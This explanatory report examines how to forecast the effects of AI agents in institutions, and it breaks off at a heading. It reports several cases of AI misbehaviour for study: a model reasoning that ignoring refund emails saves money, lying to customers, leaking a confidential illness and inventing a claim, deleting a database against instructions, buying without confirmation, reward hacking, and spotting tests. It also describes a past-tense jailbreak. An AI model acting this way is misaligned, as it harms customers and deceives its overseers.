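# Predicting the harms and benefits of AI agents in institutions

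## What has to be predicted, and why it is hard

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, email, code or websites. It is built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text and choose actions. The software around the model lets it open a database, send a message or make a payment. Companies, public bodies and research institutions now give agents work that employees used to do, and the effects often differ from what buyers and sellers expected.

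Suppose an online clothing shop receives a few hundred complaints a day. An older chatbot could recite the returns policy, but a refund agent reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the photograph of the torn lining against the policy, sends the money back, writes to the customer and corrects the stock record. Products like this are already on sale. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, added refund-processing agents to its customer service software at the start of December 2026.

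Deployment is the use of an agent by real users on real work. An evaluation is a test, usually before deployment, that estimates what the agent can do or how it will behave. An agent becomes embedded later, when people, procedures and other systems have come to depend on it. On the day of deployment, the shop can still switch the agent off and have its staff handle the queue again. A year later, it may have cut the refund team to two people, the warehouse software may rely on the agent's stock entries, and customers may expect refunds within a minute.

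AI tools cut the time the cosmetics company L'Oréal spends on each customer service case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). An adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt.

### Three things to predict

Predicting the refund agent's harms and benefits requires predicting what the agent will do, how people will use it, and how the shop will change in response. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to write, similarly states in its conclusion that the social impact of AI depends on how and where institutions deploy it, how people use it, and how different actors respond.

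The agent's own behaviour is the easiest of these to study, because the shop can test it in advance. It can replay a thousand old complaints, compare the agent's decisions with those of its staff, change the instructions and run everything again. Such tests can reveal surprises. The company Andon Labs runs a simulated vending business in which models try to make a profit. Over six runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, the reasoning text of Opus 5 included the argument that ignoring refund emails would save money, since there was no clear penalty for it. The result was partly foreseeable, because Andon Labs had already listed "lying to customers about refunds" among the faults of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Inc. reported. A shop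 would give its agent gentler instructions than "grow the balance", so these sums don't predict what its agent would pay. But they show that two models of similar standing can treat the same customers very differently, so a shop that changes its model should repeat its tests.

Some faults lie outside the model, in its connections to other systems, and no amount of testing the model alone would find them. In August 2026 a passenger asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight from New York and keep her return from Los Angeles. The assistant confirmed this, but the refund record shows that the whole booking was cancelled, and she faced a fare nearly twice as high to get home. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post, offers a likely explanation. A round trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, so removing one flight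 means reissuing the ticket. Somewhere between the assistant and the ticketing system, "cancel this flight" became "cancel this ticket", and the message to the passenger described her request instead of the outcome. This is one passenger's account and a blogger's inference. The blogger also recalls a human Delta agent voiding an entire ticket in much the same way, so any comparison with the situation before AI has to count human errors of this kind.

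How people will use the agent is harder to predict, because the shop's old complaints were written to human staff. Some customers will learn which phrases get a quick payment, and some will use agents of their own. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by the company Vals AI in which six AI assistants tried to recover a train fare after the passenger had missed the deadline for claims. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. Fable 5.1 found in a confidential email that the passenger's mother was ill, told five organisations, and wrongly gave her illness as the reason for the late claim. Vals AI ran each model once, on a single scenario, with instructions that included "I don't care what it takes", so the differences between models may be partly due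 to chance. A refund agent that performed well on letters from people may soon have to handle messages from agents that can keep writing indefinitely and sometimes invent facts. Researchers call it distribution shift when the inputs during deployment differ from those in testing, and here deploying the agent helps cause the shift.

Staff also change their habits. A clerk who checks the agent's decisions may read the first hundred carefully and then approve the next thousand with little scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues call this tendency automation bias, and cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together.

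The third prediction, how the institution will change, is the hardest. The time the agent saves could go into shorter waits, a smaller team or a more generous returns policy, or it could be lost to a longer queue at the warehouse. Managers decide, often under pressure from rivals, and lawmakers then react to their decisions. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back, as PYMNTS reported in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A shop that had dismissed its refund team would have to find staff again, which nobody could have predicted by testing the agent, because the need comes from a new law.

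Prediction tends to get harder as we move from what the agent does, to how people use it, to how the institution responds. A shop can run its refund agent thousands of times in an afternoon, but it can observe only a sample of its customers, and it will go through its own reorganisation once, over months or years. Errors in the first two predictions also carry into the third, because the institution's response depends on what the agent does and how people use it. Broad predictions can reverse this order. For example, it is safer to predict that a shop with a cheap refund agent will employ fewer refund clerks than to predict what the agent will do with one unusual email.

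### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of foreseeing such changes in time to influence them is older than AI. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

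Suppose the refund agent rejects valid complaints more often when customers write in a language other than English. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems tend to perform worse outside English. In the first month the shop has a dozen such cases, which look like noise, and it could easily withdraw the agent. After two years the records show the pattern clearly, but the staff who could have taken over have left and two other systems use the agent's output, so withdrawing it is much harder, even if nobody was careless. Governments face the same problem at a larger scale and with slower tools, which is why *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects this dilemma to the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

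Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, though many writers cite it as if it were. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation mention the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Much of that argument is about making mistakes easy to correct. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open, choosing technology that tolerates errors, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. For the shop this might mean keeping three trained clerks, capping what the agent can pay out by itself, and signing a contract that allows a change of model. Each of these measures gives up part of the savings the shop bought the agent for, and a manager who has seen no harm so far will find them hard to defend.

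Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few very large ones, because small units leave more room to change course. Ten thousand shops with refund agents are closer to one large unit than to many small ones if most of them rent the same model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now underpin applications across healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them at once.

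### Four features that weaken foresight

Collingridge wrote about technology in general. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) examine what agents add to the difficulty. They don't draw a sharp line between agents and other software, but they name four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. The shop tells its agent to settle complaints fairly and cheaply, but doesn't say how. A tester then has to consider a wide range of methods the agent might use instead of checking a list of steps. Chan and colleagues point out that better solutions also come from this wider range, so the benefits are as hard to foresee as the harms.

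Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. Suppose an AI agent decides a shop's refunds. If a clerk approves each payment, the clerk's common sense filters out the oddest decisions, and the shop's past experience with refunds remains a fair guide to what will happen. Without the clerk, the odd refunds are paid too, and the shop finds out later from its accounts.

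Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were pursuing a particular measurable objective. If an institution tells the agent to lower the cost per complaint, the cost will probably fall, but that prediction doesn't cover how the agent will lower it. Chan and colleagues recall a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and scored highly by circling off the track forever without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose. They cite evidence that it can increase abruptly as models grow, because more capable models are better at finding ways to score highly that the designers did not think of. The unanswered refund emails in the vending simulation look like reward hacking in a business setting.

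Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another, or predicts over a long period. An agent that handles a dispute in ten steps, with three options at each, could take 59,049 different paths, and an early choice changes what the later ones mean. A reviewer who inspects any one decision learns little about the plan it belongs to.

Chan and colleagues were writing when AI agents had barely reached the public, and they correctly expected commercial incentives to outweigh the known failures. Their main worry was systemic, delayed harm, in which actions that each look unimportant add up to damage that is hard to repair. They suspected that a rent-setting algorithm had raised housing costs across the United States in this way. Audits, they add, usually examine systems already in use, so it is difficult to audit a system thoroughly before wide deployment.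 Small experiments and simulations can still reveal harms worth investigating, but finding none does not establish that a system is safe.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

Most of what anyone knows about an agent before deployment comes from evaluations. Performance in these tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". One of several causes they identify is that many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, do not measure the skill they are meant to test. A model may use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or may have seen the questions during training.

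Even a sound benchmark can miss problems that appear in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. A shop might well request the same adjustment for an agent that talks to annoyed customers, and the agent's benchmark scores would not show the added errors. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

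Testers cannot anticipate every input. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. The gap between tests and real use affects benefits as well as harms, and Bengio and colleagues find that controlled tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

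Decision-makers face an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge stressed how hard it becomes to change a technology once society depends on it, while Bengio and colleagues stress that the facts arrive late and may concern a system that has since been replaced. For example, their own work covers research published before December 2025, and all six assistants in the train-fare simulation are newer than that.

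Delaying deployment does some harm in either version. If the refund agent would have paid honest customers in a minute instead of a week, they keep waiting a week for their refunds until it is deployed.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A checkable forecast states an event, a probability and a date: "There is an 80% chance that by 30 June 2027 the agent will have paid at least one refund above £500 that the shop's policy forbids." It also needs a rule for deciding whether the event happened, such as a monthly audit of all large payments. By contrast, nothing could refute the prediction that "the agent may mishandle some refunds". Chan and colleagues suggest that the young science of forecasting could help anticipate the effects of new systems, and forecasting depends on statements that events can prove wrong.

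A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an analyst gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the analyst may have been wrong or unlucky. A record of many forecasts makes it possible to tell error from bad luck. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and so on.

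The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (probability − outcome)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, forecasting 80% gives an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while forecasting either 100% or 60% gives 0.20.

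Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. Suppose 100 shops deploy refund agents and 26 of them rehire refund staff within a year. A forecaster who gives every shop a 26% chance of rehiring is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the shops that will rehire from those that won't. This forecaster's average Brier score is 0.19 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 20 shops a 90% chance, and 18 of them rehire. The other 80 shops get a 10% chance, and 8 of them rehire. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. The first forecast is a baseline, a simple prediction that a more elaborate method has to beat to be worth using.

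Forecasts about an agent are harder to score when someone can still change the agent. If the shop reads "80%" and prevents the event by capping payments at £500, the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 even though the warning worked. A conditional forecast ("if the shop leaves the limits as they are") avoids this problem, but it can be scored only if the shop does leave them. The Brier score also treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which few managers would.

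Forecasts also differ greatly in how often they can be checked. A refund agent makes thousands of decisions a month, so someone forecasting its behaviour soon learns how accurate the forecasts are. Forecasts of how customers will adapt take longer to check. A forecast of whether the shop will rehire its clerks can be checked only once, perhaps a year later, and by then the shop may be using a different model.

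## Whether more capable agents behave more predictably

A well-known argument gives a reason to expect more surprises when a shop replaces its refund agent with a more capable one, though the shop will probably expect fewer. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers did not play chess that well, so they could not have foreseen all its moves by studying the board.

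*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who met the problem when he tried to invent characters cleverer than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI, quotes his expectation that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents the idea as an impossibility proof, arguing that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions by which a smarter-than-human system will reach its objectives.

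Spectators who could not guess Deep Blue's next move could still predict that it would beat a club player, and that prediction became safer as the program got stronger. The argument also covers only prediction without machine aid. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could set up the position and watch what it played, much as the shop replays old complaints before deployment. Unpredictability in one domain also need not spread to others. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, yet knows that it won't knock the board over. A refund agent that can only choose a sum between £0 and £500 is similarly limited. An agent with a browser, an email account and a company card can act in many more ways, so its owner can rule out far less.

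Deep Blue's victories were easy to predict partly because chess has a rule for who has won, whereas an instruction such as "settle complaints fairly and cheaply" has no rule for whether it has been met. A more capable agent will probably cut costs if told to, but it doesn't follow that it will treat people fairly. LessWrong also applies the principle to agents that design their own successors. The designer has to approve a successor without knowing what it will see or do, so the designer must rely on general statements that hold in every case. Similarly, a manager buying a refund agent can check that every payment above £500 requires a clerk's approval, without having to predict individual decisions.

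In 2022 and 2023 researchers debated a related question, whether anyone could predict what a larger model would be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and size, while particular skills can appear abruptly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time below 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 8% of the time at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models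 a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. If a model gets each of five digits right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Giving partial credit smoothed the curves, and more than 92% of the claimed jumps on a large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review later evidence on both sides, including jumps that survive smoother scoring and a comparison of thousands of models that found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. For a shop whose agent issues refunds, the all-or-nothing score is still the relevant one, because a single wrong digit makes the refund wrong.

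An institution needs to know what an agent can do and whether it will do the same thing when given the same case twice. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's contrast between the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence and the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator. Deep Blue showed the creative kind when it surprised people with moves better than their own. A refund agent that pays for a torn lining on Monday and refuses an identical claim on Tuesday shows the noisy kind, which requires no intelligence. Greater capability might increase creative unpredictability and reduce noise. Noise is easier to measure, since researchers only have to give the agent the same task again.

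### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models to measure reliability separately from average success rate. By reliability they mean how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs. They took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers have to show in advance that a system will not fail badly. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all older than the strongest models of December 2026.

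Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used the airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a customer, consults a database and then changes a booking, cancels it or pays a refund. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so they kept only the other 26. Each task is therefore almost 4% of that benchmark, and small differences between models on it mean little.

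Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed names and formats, for example turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, read the records and checked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. From these results the researchers computed twelve metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1.

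| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way | Low for all models |
| | Mix of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action | Clearly higher than for order |
| | Order of actions | Whether attempts take the same steps in the same order | Lower than for mix |
| | Resources | Whether attempts cost about the same | Very variable on GAIA |
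| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Environment | Success when formats and names change | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Prompt | Success when the instructions are reworded | Differs widely; modest gains in the newest models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | Clear gains |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed | Gains on τ-bench, none or a decline on GAIA |
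| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | Gains mainly on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Clear gains |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are | Mostly low to moderate harm |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the shop's question. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

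The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half succeed.

Two refund agents can each handle 90% of complaints correctly but differ in outcome consistency. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every complaint, its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If the second always succeeds on nine tenths of the complaints and always fails on the rest, its outcome consistency is 1, because the complaints it always gets right contribute (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 and those it always gets wrong contribute (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. An ordinary benchmark would give both agents the same score. But the shop can learn that the second agent fails on, say, orders paid for with two cards, and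 send those to a clerk. It can't tell in advance which complaints the first agent will get wrong.

The score also measures how reliably a trial run predicts the real one. Two attempts at the same task end alike with probability (1 + score) ÷ 2, which is 82% for the first agent and 100% for the second. The chess argument allows prediction by running a copy, but the first agent's copy would end differently nearly one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could, so some of this variation comes from other sources, such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the server.

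High consistency is not always good, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. If a better model raises its success rate on a hard task from zero to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Measurements based on five attempts also tend to overestimate consistency. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly.

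### What improved and what did not

Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on τ-bench because it limits their actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. This explanation would fit Yudkowsky's point about the size of the board, though Rabanser and colleagues add that task difficulty might also explain the difference.

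Calibration improved a great deal. Older models were often confident about tasks they had failed, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, state confidence close to their actual success rates. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks went wrong, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. An agent without discrimination, like the forecaster who gave every shop the same 26% chance of rehiring, might report 70% confidence on every complaint and get 70% right. The shop would then know roughly how many answers were wrong, but not which ones.

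Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were minor. The most common fault in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. They report safety separately, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

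In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors but, surprisingly, some did much worse when the same request was reworded. On GAIA, a rewording could lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step built on that change. On τ-bench, agents had fewer actions to choose from, which limited the damage. Rabanser and colleagues did not test any change as large as a new database layout, so the high scores for handling faults and format changes may be a poor guide to how agents would cope when a shop replaces its warehouse software.

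Size helped with calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the smaller models may also have failed reliably, which the formula counts as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give that explanation for models that looked more consistent on harder tasks. Both effects could be at work, and the difference matters to a buyer because reliable failure does much more harm than variation among good solutions.

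Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that agents will eventually become reliable as they become more capable. They agree that a perfect agent is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that models master. The consistency formula gives the objection some support, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average cannot score below 0.64 on consistency, and one that succeeds 99% of the time cannot score below 0.96. Better models should therefore become consistent almost automatically on routine complaints. The problem remains on harder work, which institutions tend to give agents as they improve.

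A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users weight the metrics to suit their purpose. They also accept that an agent's reliability could differ with other software around the model, since they tried only one such setup per benchmark. They used a model to judge safety, which adds its own errors.

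It is unclear whether the metrics can predict real failures. Rabanser and colleagues take three known cases: a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They match each case to metrics that could have given a warning, such as compliance for Operator and calibration for the chatbot. The matches are plausible, but they made them knowing what had gone wrong. Before release, someone at Replit would have needed to think of testing whether the agent still obeyed "do not delete the database" when the instruction was reworded.

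The consequences of an agent's failures depend on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to a clerk who checks its drafts, but unacceptable if it pays refunds by itself. Chan and colleagues described this difference as directness of impact. Because of it, the same agent can be reliable enough for one shop but not for another.

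### Systematic and random errors

Outcome consistency records whether attempts differ in success or failure. It doesn't distinguish an agent that makes the same mistake each time from one that fails in a new way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study that difference, in research for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

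Suppose the correct refund is £50. One agent always pays £60. Its average payment is £10 too high, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is 0. Another agent pays £40 half the time and £60 half the time. Its average payment is correct, so its bias is 0, but each payment is £10 from the average, so its variance is 100. Both agents have a mean squared error of 100. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

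The first agent's overpayments add up to a large and steady loss, and a few spot checks would reveal the pattern. The second agent treats identical customers differently, but its total spending looks correct in the accounts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models, which comes in several sizes. All of these date from 2025 or earlier, well before the newest agents in the Princeton study. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about a model's attitudes, such as its attitude to its own survival. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the options, and for software repairs, they compared which automatic tests its code passed.

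Models' errors were more scattered when they reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much text a model produced before answering, or by how many actions it took, and found that error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Harder questions take longer, so this could have reflected difficulty. They therefore compared the shorter and longer halves of the attempts at each question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Telling a model to use a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

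The effect of model size on predictability depends on question difficulty. Among the Qwen3 models, larger versions made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. On the easy groups, their remaining errors also became more systematic. On the hardest group, the share of random error stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. As the models grew, systematic error (bias) fell at a similar rate for all groups, while random error (variance) fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

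Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model becomes more predictable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 10 and 20. Total error drops from 100 to 30 and variance halves, yet error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The larger model is more predictable in any sense that would matter to the shop. The Qwen3 results look like this on the hardest questions, where larger models had less variance as well as less bias. These results are consistent with the expectation that capability reduces noise on a fixed set of questions, but they suggest that noise disappears slowly on difficult ones.

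Hägele and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the refund agent with a 90% chance of being right on every complaint, a majority vote among three independent attempts would be right 97% of the time, and among five attempts 99%. Voting would not help the agent that always fails on the same tenth of complaints. Both methods work only before the agent has acted. The shop can collect five decisions before making one payment, but it cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer. Hägele and colleagues expect this to limit averaging for agents that act in the world.

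### Criticisms and replies

The paper drew quick criticism, much of it on LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected first to the word "incoherent". In ordinary English the word suggests muddled and ineffective behaviour, but by the paper's definition a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost wholly incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A member of the paper's team agreed in the comments that the word was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

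RobertM also disputed the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", arguing that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as size grew on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a firm link between intelligence and incoherent errors.

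Those two settings are weak evidence about agents, though. In one, 11 people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies, famous people and AI models, by either intelligence or coherence. The entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. In the other, the researchers trained very small networks, of at most about 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. The third setting is the only one with working language models, and its results were mixed. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post after the criticism. They now call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe their finding about long tasks as their most robust.

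*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a second LessWrong post, suggests that the questions themselves may explain that finding. Whichever model is reasoning, a short chain of reasoning can make only a few answers to a question look plausible, and a long chain can make more of them look plausible. Splitting the attempts at each question into halves would not remove this effect. The correlation holds even if this objection is right, and it is useful for forecasting how an agent will fail because it implies more scattered errors on long jobs. It would not justify forcing the agent to think less in order to make it more predictable.

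People disagree most about what the findings imply for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. RobertM thinks that results from small models don't support this conclusion, and a commenter under the post found it odd to call agents less coherent while the industry measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the blog post were sloppy but answered that developers are reducing total error, whereas the paper is about what kind of error remains. He also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The critics seem right that the evidence doesn't support conclusions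 about such systems. Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the result on long tasks but argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues tested only tasks with a correct answer that everyone could agree on, a limit they acknowledge and one that matters more to institutions than the dispute over superintelligence. An institution's instructions often don't fully state what it wants, as with the shop that asks for a low cost per complaint and also hopes to keep its customers. The gap between the stated objective and the intended one adds a source of bias that a better model does not shrink. Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias would become the main source of error as the others approach zero. A very capable refund agent might then consistently refuse every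 claim that the customer is unlikely to pursue. Repeated runs would show the pattern only if the shop's tests included such customers and someone counted those refusals as errors.

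## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before its release

Before OpenAI releases a model, its researchers take conversations that people had with the previous model, have the new one write the next reply, and count how often that reply breaks a rule. They call this deployment simulation. A shop could do something similar on a much smaller scale by testing a new refund agent on old complaints. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains the method and reports a trial on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers forecast how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour among real users.

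Most tests before a release cannot produce such a forecast, because they use questions chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's standard set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that led an earlier model to misbehave. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the prompts about sexual content and 9.1% of those about violence. In everyday use, however, forbidden sexual content was more common than forbidden violent content, appearing in about 89 of every 100,000 replies compared with about 11. Difficult prompts are useful for stress-testing a model, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user will get a bad answer.

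### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers take recent conversations with the model now in use, pick user messages at random, and remove the old model's reply to each chosen message and everything after it. The remaining part, called a prefix, may contain several earlier exchanges. The unreleased model then writes its own reply to each prefix, in software that resembles the real product, and no user sees the result.

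An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind, they write instructions for a grader and then keep those instructions fixed. In this study the grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. It checks every simulated reply, and the share it flags for each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of real replies.

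Because the grader's instructions stay fixed, a gap between forecast and outcome cannot come from a change in the definition of a lie. But the forecast covers only what the grader will flag. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after the release, the two figures could match while both were wrong. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders for earlier safety reports but accept that the graders may be imperfect.

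Each simulation stops after one reply. Real users follow up, rephrase or push harder, and a model's early mistakes can affect the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What OpenAI predicted, and when

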